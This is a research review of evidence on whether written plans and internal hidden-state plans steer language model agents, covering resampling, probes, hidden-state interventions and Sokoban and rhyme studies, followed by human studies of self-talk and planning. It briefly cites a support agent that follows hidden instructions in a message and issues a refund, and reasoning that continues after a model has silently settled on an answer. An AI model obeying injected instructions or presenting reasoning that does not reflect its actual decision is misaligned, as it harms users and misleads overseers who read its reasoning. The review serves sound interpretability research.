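The closest work on agents resamples individual steps, not written plans. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer support agent that reads a message containing hidden instructions, looks up the order, decides on a refund and issues it. To find which step was responsible for the refund, Shah's software keeps the run up to a given step, has the same model choose that step again, and lets the agent continue many times. Shah checked the method on artificial examples with known causes and demonstrated it with simulated tools.

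Resampling an early step also resamples every later decision, so an irrelevant step can appear to matter. Mahale (2026) gives a four-step example in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*. The first and third steps are coin tosses that affect nothing. The second is a coin toss that matters, the fourth copies it 90% of the time, and the outcome is the average of the second and fourth. If a run ends with an outcome of 1, resampling from either the first or the second step lowers the average outcome to 0.5, so the irrelevant first step gets the same score as the decisive second one.

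Shah's solution is to pick the last step at which resampling still makes a clear difference. In Mahale's chain, this rule selects the fourth step, which carries out the decision, instead of the second, which made it. Another solution is to compare continuations from just before and just after each step, as Bogdan and colleagues do. When the decisive toss comes up 1, the expected outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.95, while the irrelevant toss leaves it at 0.5.

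Mahale's other objection is harder to answer. If the model makes the same choice every time, resampling provides no alternative to compare it with, so the measured effect is zero even if much depends on that choice. For example, if an agent always plans to reproduce a bug first, an experimenter could test that line of the plan only by replacing it with a handwritten one. Mahale published a design for an experiment on a working system but did not run it.

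To apply the method to a written plan, an experimenter would cut the trajectory before the agent writes the plan and let it write many versions. This would randomize whole plans rather than single lines, so the versions that include a failing test might also be more careful in other ways. To measure the effect of the test alone, the experimenter would have to cut the plan just before the line about the test.

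### Plans the model would not write, and the cost

Resampling can only compare plans that the model might have produced, so it cannot show whether an agent would obey an unusual restriction from its user, such as leaving the production database alone. Testing this requires an instructed plan, which brings uncertainty about how the model treats text it did not write.

It can also miss an influence that is spread over many sentences. In another experiment in *Thought Branches*, a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question biased the model's reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The researchers copied growing portions of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. As the portions grew, the model usually became gradually more likely to give the hinted answer, with no single sentence responsible. A plan might influence an agent in the same way, through small changes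 to dozens of thoughts.

The amount of computation is a more practical limit. The traces in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Resampling one of them 100 times at every sentence takes 14,400 continuations. If these average half the length of the trace, that is about 30 million tokens. In an agent, every continuation from a plan at the start is almost a complete run, and the software must first restore the files to their earlier state. Testing one line of the plan for each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, with 100 runs in each of two conditions, would take 100,000 runs, nearly five times as many as in Liu and colleagues' entire study. Actions such as sending a real email cannot be repeated safely.

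It takes less compute to resample once from each sentence across many runs and pool the results for sentences with similar meanings. *Thought Branches* did this with a model that decided whether to interview job candidates, using 500 traces for each version of a résumé. Remarks that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by as much as 7.5 percentage points. Coding agents often write similar lines about testing or validation, so the same approach might work for their plans. It would estimate the usual effect of such a line, but not whether the line mattered in a particular run.

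## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can delete, swap or resample text without looking inside the model. If they have its weights, they can also examine the numbers it computes before producing each token. They have used these numbers to study whether a plan still affects the computation several steps after the agent wrote it, how early a model's answer becomes fixed, and whether a model can have a plan that it never writes down.

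### Hidden states, probes and interventions

As a transformer processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, each list has 8,192 numbers. The model can use the hidden states of earlier tokens when it processes later ones, so something computed at one token can affect a word much further on without appearing in the text.

A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from hidden states. For example, a researcher could give several hundred bug reports to the agent that has to fix the crash on 29 February, record its hidden states just after it reads each one, and note whether it later writes a failing test. The researcher could then train a probe on these records to predict which reports lead to a test. If the probe also works on new bugs, the hidden states contain information that predicts whether the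 agent will write a failing test.

If a probe can predict a test from a model's hidden states, that doesn't mean the model uses the information to decide on the test. As with plan adherence, the task can produce both the hidden states and the test. When a model represents what the bug report says, a probe may be able to predict the test from those hidden states, even if the model only decides on the test ten steps later.

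Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing its hidden states and observing what it does. Steering adds a chosen pattern of numbers to a hidden state, ablation removes one, and patching replaces the state with one recorded on a different input. But strong steering can produce states the model would never reach by itself, just as a sentence written by a researcher can be unlike anything the model would write. If an edit has little effect, as in the grid-world experiments by Okcu and colleagues, the researchers may have edited the wrong place.

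### Replaying a run with the plan taken out

In *Plans Don't Persist* (since revised and renamed *Plans Fade Fast*), Mehta and Datta (2026) measured how much a plan affects hidden states as a run continues. They ran a ReAct agent based on Llama-3.1-70B on 80 household tasks from ALFWorld. Early in each run, they prompted the agent to state its complete plan, and both the prompt and the plan then stayed in its context.

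The researchers then fed the model the same run again, with identical actions and observations but without the request and the plan. They call this replay pairing. At each step they compared the hidden states at the last token before the model's response:

contrast(s, ℓ) = 1 − cos(h_A(s, ℓ), h_B(s, ℓ)),

where h_A is the hidden state at step s and layer ℓ with the plan in the history, and h_B is the hidden state without it. The contrast is 0 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Before the plan appears the two histories are identical, and the contrast was close to zero there, as it should be.

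The contrast averaged 0.453 across the sampled layers at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the next action, corresponding to angles of roughly 57 and 27 degrees. The drop was about fourfold for all six types of task, including those whose plans had six to eight steps. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar drop on 20 tasks, from 0.382 to 0.068. Both models belong to the same family, and it is unclear whether the contrast fades as quickly in other models. Mehta and Datta make no claim about them because their older data from Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 did not include matched runs with and without a plan.

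The contrast measures how much the plan's text and the request for it change the model's current computation. It does not measure memory, because the plan was still in the context at every step of the first run.

Part of the initial peak probably has little to do with planning. Right after the plan, only one of the two histories ends with a long added exchange, while one step later both end with the same action and observation. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that the contrast mixes the plan's content with the history's length, the positions of later tokens and the conversation's structure. Replacing the plan with filler of the same length, or with the plan from a different task, could separate these factors.

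Both histories also contain the actions of the agent that had the plan. If the plan sent the agent to the countertop, where it found the mug, the replay without the plan still includes the visit and the mug, so the contrast doesn't measure that influence.

A given contrast also doesn't correspond to any particular change in behaviour. A small difference in the hidden state might change a close decision, while a large one might leave the action unchanged. Mehta and Datta added the direction associated with the plan to layer 32, where the contrast was largest, and the success rate went from 54.7% to 56.0%. This overall change is probably noise, since the first three rounds of runs showed a gain of 8.9 points and the next two a loss of 10.0.

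Reasoning models add a further difficulty because they restate parts of the plan in their reasoning before each action. Deleting the original plan therefore leaves much of its content in the history that is meant to lack it. Resampling experiments had the same problem when models rewrote sentences that researchers had deleted. To address this, Mehta and Datta also removed the earlier reasoning from both histories. They did this for only five pairs of runs with a reasoning model derived from Llama, which is too few to show how much difference removing the reasoning makes.

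The first version of the paper made the stronger claim that standard agents do not carry plans forward in their hidden states and depend on rereading them. It also reported a twelvefold drop on HotpotQA. The revision excludes that result because the software had put the plan back into the supposedly plan-free history before the second measurement, which would make the two histories look alike whether or not the plan's effect had faded. The revision also drops the claim that removing earlier reasoning recovered a large hidden signal, because its figures came from separate runs.

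### When the software drops old messages

The contrast would matter in practice if it showed what happens when an agent loses its plan. Mehta and Datta also ran Llama-3.1-70B on 30 ALFWorld tasks, five times each, under four rules for handling old messages.

| What stays in the context | Successful runs, out of 150 | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85 | 56.7 |
| Instructions and the last four messages | 33 | 22.0 |
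| The same, plus the plan | 31 | 20.7 |
| The same, plus reminders of the plan when a probe triggers them | 37 | 24.7 |

Dropping old messages lowered the agent's success rate by 34.7 percentage points. The paper's first version attributed this to losing the plan, but the old messages also recorded which cupboards the agent had searched, where it had seen things, and what it had already done. If losing the plan had been the main cause, keeping it should have restored much of the performance, but the agent that kept its plan succeeded in two fewer runs than the one that didn't.

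The result doesn't show that the plan was useless either. Suppose a plan says to take a mug, clean it and put it in the coffee machine. An agent that sees only the plan and its last few messages may not know whether it has cleaned the mug. The plan might help only when the agent also has a record of its progress. None of the four rules tests this, which would require keeping the full history and deleting only the plan.

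The smaller differences in the table are also unreliable. The 150 runs cover only 30 tasks, so they are not independent, and the three shortened contexts differ in length. Runs that dropped the messages and added reminders, about six per run, had four more successes than runs that only dropped the messages. In a separate experiment on 30 tasks, repeatedly reinserting the plan changed the number of solved tasks by at most one. Reminders helped SWE-agent in experiments by Liu and colleagues, but those runs were in large code repositories, where an agent has many more ways to go off course.

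### Answers that appear before the model states them

A model can settle on an answer before it writes that answer down. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on multiple-choice questions. They compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer from the beginning of its reasoning. The first was a probe that combined hidden states from all the tokens so far, because a probe that used a single token did little better than chance. The second was to cut off the reasoning and force an answer. In the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text and judged whether the model had indicated an answer yet.

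On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice accurately from the start, while the reader of the text could do so only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the probe and the forced answers were much less accurate at first and improved gradually, roughly in step with what the text revealed. In one MMLU question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was already over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

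Boppana and colleagues use a rate to compare how fast the probe and the text reader improve during the reasoning. A value near zero means that they improve at about the same speed. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so difficulty had a weaker effect. The rate can miss a gap between the two, because a probe that stays ahead of the text reader by a constant amount scores zero.

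They call reasoning "performative" when the model continues to deliberate in writing without revealing that it is already confident. Such a model may simply be checking an answer it recalled immediately, so the word may wrongly suggest a pretence. Some of the reasoning was also substantive. Remarks expressing reconsideration, realisation or a change of course were more than twice as frequent in responses where the probe had not been confident throughout. In a question about Python, the probe favoured an answer that was correct for Python 2. When the model noticed that the question was about Python 3, its text and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

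Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the point where the answer settles more precisely. They cut reasoning off after each sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence pᵢ in it. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump:

i* = argmax over i of (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁).

For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so confidence usually rose suddenly. In many runs, the model first assigned high confidence to one or more other answers and then dropped them, so the reasoning before the boundary helped determine the final answer.

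The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for Google's Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the questions. Okcu and colleagues defined their commitment point differently, but its median for gpt-oss-20b in the grid world, 49%, falls within the range for that model.

Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty made a large difference, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. But Scalena and colleagues discarded every case in which the model answered correctly without reasoning. Such questions probably account for much of the early confidence on MMLU, so leaving them out would make difficulty appear less important.

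Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. The setup made the answer more likely to survive the later changes, because the model still had all of the earlier reasoning unaltered in its context. When they changed half of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of cases, so the later text can evidently still affect the answer, even if it has no effect in an ordinary run.

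Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the answer. They accept that it may matter in follow-up turns, but they did not test agents, where it may affect later actions. Suppose an agent has decided to open the date module, and then adds that it will write a failing test once it has found the function. The remark comes too late to influence the current action, but if it stays in the context, it could be why the agent writes the test three steps later.

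### A Sokoban player that has no language

The clearest case of planning without words comes from a network that has never processed language. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error. It has no built-in game simulator or search procedure. It sees an 8×8 board with four boxes and four targets, updates its internal state three times, and chooses a move. Part of that state carries over to the next move.

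The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the player would push a box off it and which way. Each probe used only the part of the network's state for that square and had just 160 parameters, so it could hardly have computed a solution by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead of the network's state.

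Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of the moves to come, usually with connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues observed these paths growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at a time. In some levels, the network first laid out a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network stand still for the first five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate, as expected if the network used the time to improve its plan.

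To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a long route and a short one, which the network normally took. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. This table gives the success rates, in percent, for the probe's patterns and for random patterns of a similar size.

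| Layer edited | Player's route, probe's patterns | Player's route, random | Box's route, probe's patterns | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random patterns sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely from one pattern to another. Perhaps any disturbance on the short route can make the network avoid it. The probes' patterns were much more effective, though, and an intervention counted as a success only if the network also completed the rest of the level. In some examples, the whole decoded plan changed after the edit, including squares that the researchers had not touched.

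The probe had found information that the network uses, so planning does not always require a stated plan. This result may not carry over directly to language model agents, because the Sokoban network can carry its internal state from one move to the next, while a language model agent has to recover everything from its context. Bush and colleagues also repeated the edit to the short route at every step, so the experiment shows that the internal plan guides the moves, but not that the network stores one plan and follows it to the end. It may be planning again at each move, with the whole board in view.

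### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

For language models, the best-known example is a rhyming couplet. In one from Anthropic, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude's second line ends in "rabbit". The researchers expected Claude to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyming word before writing the line that would end with it. They broke the model's hidden states down into features, patterns that each tend to correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for possible rhyming words became active at the line break before the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated others, the line ended differently. The same change at other tokens had no effect, so the model made its choice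 at the line break, and that choice affected a word several words later.

Other models don't necessarily work this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In all three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line boundary, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched the hidden states, they found that only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 relied on this information. With probes alone, they would have found plans in the other models that those models did not act on.

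*What's the plan?* reports that steering could change the rhyme in many models, as well as the answer to a question. However, steering, like editing a model's text, can make the model use a signal it would normally ignore.

Planning a line takes more than representing its last word in advance. If a model represents "rabbit" as the last word but this doesn't influence the words in between, "rabbit" may no longer fit at the end. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if the same internal representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier text that prepares for it, as when a model writes "an" instead of "a" because "accountant" is coming. Some models met this standard. They had features for the coming noun, and removing those features changed the output. With couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far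 ahead.

### Predicting a whole response from the prompt

The evidence for longer-range planning is weaker. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the hidden states of a prompt, before the model had written any of its response. Most of their experiments used Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted the length of the response, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, which of four animals would appear in a story, which answer the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, and whether an answer would be correct. They worked less well, but still better than chance, on a different set of prompts for the same kind of task.

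Dong and colleagues define response planning so that a probe's success in predicting features of a response from the prompt's hidden states counts as evidence of planning. On that definition, a probe that only recognises hard problems would count, because hard problems tend to have longer solutions and more wrong answers. Similarly, the prompt for a story may make a rabbit more likely to appear than a bear before the model has decided anything. Dong and colleagues did not test whether changing the hidden states changed the responses, so their results show that these features are predictable but leave open whether the model planned them.

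The probes predicted the choice of animal and the correctness of an answer well at the beginning of a response, worse in the middle, and better again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a general outline followed by more local, word-by-word writing. However, they trained the probes on the prompt and then applied them to these later positions. The model may encode the same information differently in the middle of a story, and probes trained on the prompt would then miss it.

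When asked to estimate the length of their own responses, the models did much worse than the probes. Even if the information amounts to a plan, a model may be unable to report it accurately. A written plan can therefore leave out things that the model's internal state already makes likely, such as an unusually long search or a wrong answer.

### How many moves ahead

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for plans in an agent that acts over many steps. Like Okcu and colleagues, they had gpt-oss-20b move through a fully visible grid. They recorded hidden states just before the model began to reason and again just before it gave its first move. They then used a small decoder to predict the next ten moves from those states. The decoder predicted all ten at once, so it could not use its prediction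 of one move to work out the next.

This table gives the percentage of runs in which the decoder got a given number of opening moves right without a mistake.

| Opening moves, all correct | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 25 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 0.1 |

Both sets of predictions were almost never right for more than about eight moves. Random guessing is also easy to beat on a grid, because an agent often makes several moves in the same direction. If the hidden states encoded only that the goal was far to the right, a decoder could still predict "right" four times and sometimes be correct. Comparing the decoder with a rule that moves straight towards the goal would show whether the hidden states contain a route or only a direction.

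Reasoning made the next move easier to predict and the later ones harder. The accuracy of a separate probe that reconstructed the layout of the grid also fell after reasoning, from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model moves from a broad picture of the situation to the immediate choice. Alternatively, the model may have written some of the later moves in its reasoning and can look them up there, so the last hidden state no longer needs to contain them. Arghal and colleagues did not edit the hidden states and leave the question of cause to later work.

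These studies show that unwritten plans affect what language models do, but the plans cover only a word or a line of verse. The predictions in the grid fade within eight moves and may not reflect plans at all. The Sokoban network plans for most of a level, but it was trained only on that game, over 250 million moves. Nobody has yet shown that an unwritten plan guides a coding agent through forty steps of file contents and error messages.

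The architecture does not rule this out. A token's hidden states depend only on the text up to that token, so whatever the model computes while reading the bug report is still available at step 40 if the beginning of the context has not changed. Such a plan could not include anything the agent learned at step 12, and it would be lost if the software replaced the bug report with a summary. It also could not include a choice the model makes at random, such as the earlier one between UTC and local time, because that choice is not made until the model writes it down.

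## Human experiments on self-talk and planning

People have also long asked whether words guide human actions or only accompany them. Self-talk is speech that people direct at themselves. Psychologists call it private speech when it is aloud and inner speech when it is silent. Experimenters can't delete a person's inner speech and rerun the same situation, as they can with an agent's written plan. But they can interfere with inner speech for a few seconds, tell people what to say to themselves, or study people who have lost language or who report little inner speech.

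### Vygotsky's claim and Luria's rubber bulb

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the 1930s that self-talk at first accompanies or follows a child's actions and later comes before them. In his example, a small child says what a drawing shows after finishing it, while an older child says what it will show before starting. Vygotsky thought that speech that comes first can also direct the action, because it holds back the child's first impulse and makes the future part of how the child sees the situation. Over the years, self-talk becomes quieter and turns into inner speech.

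The order of events supports only part of this, because a child who says "I'm going to draw a cat" may have already decided to draw one, and might have drawn the same cat without saying anything.

Alexander Luria, who worked with Vygotsky, tried to test the causal claim with a rubber bulb connected to a device that recorded each squeeze. In one task, a child had to squeeze when a red light came on and do nothing when a blue one did. Children of three or four often squeezed at both. In *The Role of Speech in the Regulation of Normal and Abnormal Behavior* (1961), Luria reported that they did better when they said "squeeze" at the red light and kept quiet at the blue one. But when they said "don't squeeze" at the blue light, they tended to squeeze while saying it. He concluded that at this age the act of speaking sets off the movement, whatever the words mean. By about five or six, the meaning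 of the words controls the movement, and after that the child no longer needs to speak aloud.

If Luria was right, it matters a great deal whether an experiment changes the presence of speech or its content. In the ReAct experiments, placebo thoughts separate the effect of an agent writing thoughts from the effect of their content.

Luria's results did not replicate well. Miller, Shelton and Flavell (1970) gave preschool children a similar task and did not find the sequence of stages he had described. Other attempts outside the Soviet Union also failed, and Luria's reports gave few details of his samples or statistics. Tinsley and Waters (1982) later had some success with very young children and a different task, so the idea may still be right, but it is too uncertain to rely on.

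Later researchers mostly recorded children's spontaneous private speech and compared it with their performance. Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough (2010) review several such studies in *The Roles of Private Speech and Inner Speech in Planning*. In one, preschoolers who had just received help from an adult were more likely to succeed at a sorting task if they talked to themselves. Lidstone and colleagues point out that the talk may help or may merely accompany success. Children also talk more as a task gets harder, at least up to a point, but succeed less often, so talk could help every child and still show no relation to success across tasks of mixed difficulty. Bug difficulty can distort comparisons of agents' plans in the same way.

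### Keeping the inner voice busy

Researchers usually test whether self-talk helps with a task by interfering with it, a method called articulatory suppression. Participants do the task while repeating a word such as "Monday" once a second or reciting the months of the year. This occupies the system that produces speech, so they cannot easily use it to give themselves instructions or reminders. If they perform worse, self-talk may have been helping.

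It may also fall because doing two things at once is hard. Experimenters therefore compare word repetition with a second task that involves no words, most often tapping a foot at the same rate. In the notation used for agents, the estimated effect of self-talk is

P(success | do(tapping)) − P(success | do(word repetition)).

This comparison works only if tapping and word repetition are equally demanding in every other respect. Emerson and Miyake checked this with a picture-matching test that should need no words, and both tasks impaired adults' performance equally. Other controls have been less well matched. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* describes a study in which a verbal task, but not a non-verbal one, disrupted people's reasoning about someone else's false belief. When other researchers matched the two tasks better for difficulty, both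 disrupted reasoning to a similar degree, and the apparent role of language disappeared.

*Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* points out that the suppression tasks also vary a lot between laboratories. Repeating one syllable becomes almost automatic and probably leaves gaps in which a participant can think a word or two. Repeating a stranger's speech while listening to it leaves fewer gaps but takes far more attention. A null result with the syllable task may therefore mean that the task didn't fully suppress self-talk.

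### Switching between tasks

The clearest results come from tasks in which people have to keep track of what to do next. In *Working memory and the control of action*, Baddeley, Chincotta and Adlam (2001) had people work through lists of sums, either using one operation throughout or alternating between addition and subtraction. Alternating is a very small plan (add, subtract, add, subtract), and these lists took longer. Across seven experiments, articulatory suppression (repeating words during the task) mainly impaired performance on the alternating lists. More demanding second tasks impaired performance on both kinds of list, so the effect of repeating words was not just general distraction.

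Emerson and Miyake (2003), in *The role of inner speech in task switching*, also found that suppression greatly increased the extra time people need when the task changes. To find out what makes self-talk useful, they varied the difficulty of the tasks, their number, and the type of cue that indicated which task came next. Only the type of cue changed the effect of suppression. They concluded that people use inner speech to remind themselves of the coming task by calling up its name.

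If inner speech reminds people which task to do next, a written reminder should make it unnecessary. *Effect of articulatory suppression on task-switching performance* (2004) tested this. Without cues, switching impaired participants' performance more under articulatory suppression than when they tapped or did no second task. With cues, suppression did not change how much switching impaired performance. A written cue, such as a plus sign next to a sum, apparently serves the same purpose as silently saying "add".

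People, at least, seem to rely on words mainly when no visible cue can do the same job, as suggested earlier for agents and their plans. A failing test in a repository is a visible cue much like the plus sign.

Suppressing self-talk before a task begins can also impair performance. van 't Wout and Jarrold (2022) had 96 people learn a series of new tasks, each with six arbitrary rules about which response to give to which stimulus. The participants repeated words, tapped or did nothing extra only while they studied the rules. Repeating words led to worse performance afterwards, when they were free to talk to themselves again. Words seem to help people take in an instruction as well as remember to follow it, and an experiment that suppresses speech throughout cannot separate these two benefits.

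Another method measures self-talk without interfering with it. *Inner speech sustains predictable task switching* (2016) recorded the activity of muscles around the larynx while people switched between arithmetic tasks and could verbalise freely. It presents the recordings as direct evidence that inner speech supports switching. The recordings do show that people use inner speech without prompting, which suppression experiments cannot show. But they are only observations, and it would take an intervention to show that the speech had any effect.

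### Planning in the Tower of London

The Tower of London puzzle is closer to what people normally mean by planning than alternating between two operations, which barely counts as a plan. The puzzle has three coloured disks on three pegs, which can hold up to one, two and three disks respectively. The player has to turn one arrangement into another by moving one disk at a time, in as few moves as possible.

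Lidstone and colleagues gave this puzzle to children aged seven to ten in two experiments. Each child did one set of problems while repeating "Monday" and an equivalent set while tapping a foot. In the first experiment, the children could start moving disks straight away. In the second, they had to work out the moves in their heads, say how many they needed, and only then carry them out.

| | Experiment 1: move straight away | Experiment 2: work out the moves first |
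|---|---|---|
| Children | 30 | 30 |
| Average time before the first move or the answer, while tapping | 3.1 seconds | 14.3 seconds |
| Problems with private speech, while tapping | 7% | 47% |
| Problems solved, while tapping | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Effect of repeating "Monday" | None detected (F < 1) | Fewer problems solved (F = 10.55, p = .003) |

The effect in the second experiment was substantial, about 0.6 standard deviations of the differences between each child's two scores. A direct comparison also supported a real difference between the experiments (p = .02).

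Lidstone and colleagues conclude that planning depends on self-talk at this age, and that the first experiment found no effect because the children weren't planning. Those children paused only briefly before their first move, and their pauses were no longer for five-move problems than for two-move ones. They still solved as many problems as the children who had to plan. Lidstone and colleagues think it helped the children in the first experiment that the problems got steadily harder, from two moves to five. The second experiment used a mixed order.

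Another likely reason is that a child who moves a disk can see where it is and has only to choose the next move, like an agent in a maze with a full map. A child who plans the whole solution has to remember where each disk would be after two or three imaginary moves. Repeating "Monday" may disrupt this memory rather than planning itself. Lidstone and colleagues accept that planning the whole solution puts more load on memory, but reply that people have to hold a plan in mind while they evaluate it, so planning that used no memory would be of little interest.

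The second experiment also tests something narrower than Vygotsky's claim. The children repeated "Monday" only until they gave their answer, and then moved the disks without a second task. So the result is good evidence that self-talk helps children make a plan, but not that it helps them carry one out. An experiment could test this by letting children plan freely and suppressing their speech while they move the disks.

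Another possible explanation is that saying "Monday" was harder than tapping. In the second experiment, the children made errors in the word task on 19.6% of problems, compared with 8.8% for tapping. The first experiment had a similar imbalance, but suppression had no effect on the puzzles there, which counts somewhat against this explanation. However, the second version of the puzzle may leave less attention to spare.

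Lidstone and colleagues tried to show that blocked speech was responsible by checking whether suppression hurt the most talkative children most. For four-move problems, they report a correlation of 0.47 between private speech while tapping and harm from suppression. The correlations for two, three and five moves were 0.07, −0.10 and 0.21. They had predicted a relation only at intermediate difficulty, but three-move problems could also have counted as intermediate. They also describe harm as the score under suppression minus the score while tapping, so positive values would mean that suppression helped. This is probably a slip in the description, but their conclusion holds only if they actually subtracted the other way.

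In *Verbal mediation of cognition in children with Specific Language Impairment*, Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough later compared 21 children with language difficulties to 21 without, using the same puzzle and the same two secondary tasks. The groups did not differ in how much suppression affected them. Below-average language evidently doesn't stop children from using the language they have to guide themselves.

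### Conflicting results in adults

For adults, the results on planning conflict. Phillips and colleagues (1999) gave people aged 18 to 25 a harder version of the puzzle with five disks. Repeating a word did not make their solutions worse at any level of difficulty. It made them faster, and on the hardest problems they spent less time planning before the first move. Without word repetition, they had planned for about 15 seconds on those problems, so a failure to plan can't explain the null result, though it might explain the children's. The study had no tapping condition, but this matters little because accuracy did not fall.

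Memory Key's *Teaching those with ASD to 'talk things through' may help them plan* describes another study, which gave a five-disk puzzle to 15 autistic adults and 16 other adults of similar age and IQ. Word repetition impaired planning in the comparison group but not in the autistic group. General distraction should have affected both groups, so the autistic adults were probably planning without self-talk, perhaps by picturing the disks. Teenagers in a study by Wallace and colleagues (2009) also needed more moves when self-talk was suppressed, though this study again had no tapping condition.

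Age could explain part of the disagreement, if adults rely on words less than children do. But 16 people is a small group, and the puzzles and instructions also differed. It seems safer to conclude that adults can plan this kind of puzzle in more than one way, and that the experimenter's procedure affects which way they choose.

### What the wider literature supports

Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan (2022), in *Verbal interference paradigms*, reviewed 101 studies with at least one experiment that used verbal interference and a control task. They concluded that inner speech probably helps when people can use it to cue their own behaviour, when they have to remember or sort things that have obvious names, and when it serves as a workspace, as in mental arithmetic. They found less evidence that it helps with reasoning about visual detail or about things that are hard to name.

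The Tower of London falls between these categories because people can easily say "red to the left, then blue on top", but they can also see the arrangement. This may be why the results depend so much on who takes part and how. The review left out clinical and developmental research, so we can't use it to judge how far the findings from children hold up. It is also limited by imperfect controls in the studies it covers, such as second tasks that were too easy.

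Most of this work measures how much worse people perform when their self-talk is suppressed, and they can still do a task reasonably well even after a large drop. For example, they can still switch between addition and subtraction, but more slowly. In the terms defined earlier for agents, self-talk improves performance in these tasks but isn't necessary for it. It helps more when people's surroundings don't show them the next step.

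Self-talk probably helps more when a task requires people to keep in mind something they cannot see. Hard tasks often require this, but difficulty alone doesn't seem to increase the benefit. The children talked during 34% of two-move problems and 60% of five-move problems, but the longer problems also gave them more time to talk. Suppression reduced their success about equally at every length, and harder arithmetic made no difference to Emerson and Miyake's results.

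### People with little or no language to use

Suppression lasts a few minutes at most, but people with global aphasia, which usually follows a stroke, can barely produce or understand language at any time. In *Language and Thought Are Not the Same Thing* (2016), Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley reviewed studies of people with this condition. Some could still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, work out what another person was thinking, and find their way around.

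Varley and colleagues (2005) tested three men whose aphasia left them unable to use sentence grammar. The men could still solve sums with brackets, which require doing the steps in the right order. These cases are strong counterexamples to the view that a person must state each step, silently or aloud, to carry out a sequence in order.

Studies of stroke patients leave open the possibility that language makes a difference. Baldo and colleagues (2005) gave stroke patients a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. Those with worse language also tended to sort worse. Larger strokes could cause both problems, but they can't explain why healthy adults also sorted worse under articulatory suppression. The patients in these studies had also used language for decades before their strokes. They may have used words to learn skills that they could later use without words. Similarly,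 Jingyu Liu and colleagues found that training an agent to reason before acting also improved the actions it chose without reasoning.

Some people have intact language but say they rarely or never hear words in their heads. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) call this anendophasia. They compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The group with less inner speech remembered words less well and found it harder to judge whether words rhymed, but was no worse at switching between tasks.

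This is surprising, given how strongly suppression affects task switching. People with little inner speech may have found other cues over the years. Nedergaard has said that some of them tapped a different finger for each task, which would be a reminder without words. Someone who normally uses words and suddenly cannot has no time to develop such a substitute, so suppression may exaggerate how much people need self-talk. Some participants who reported little inner speech may also use it without noticing, since the researchers relied on their own descriptions.

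None of the four experiments tested planning over many steps, so it is unknown whether these people would do worse at the Tower of London if they had to work out the whole solution before starting. Most of the aphasia research did not test this kind of planning either. Its closest task is probably finding one's way around, where the streets themselves provide many of the cues.

### If-then plans

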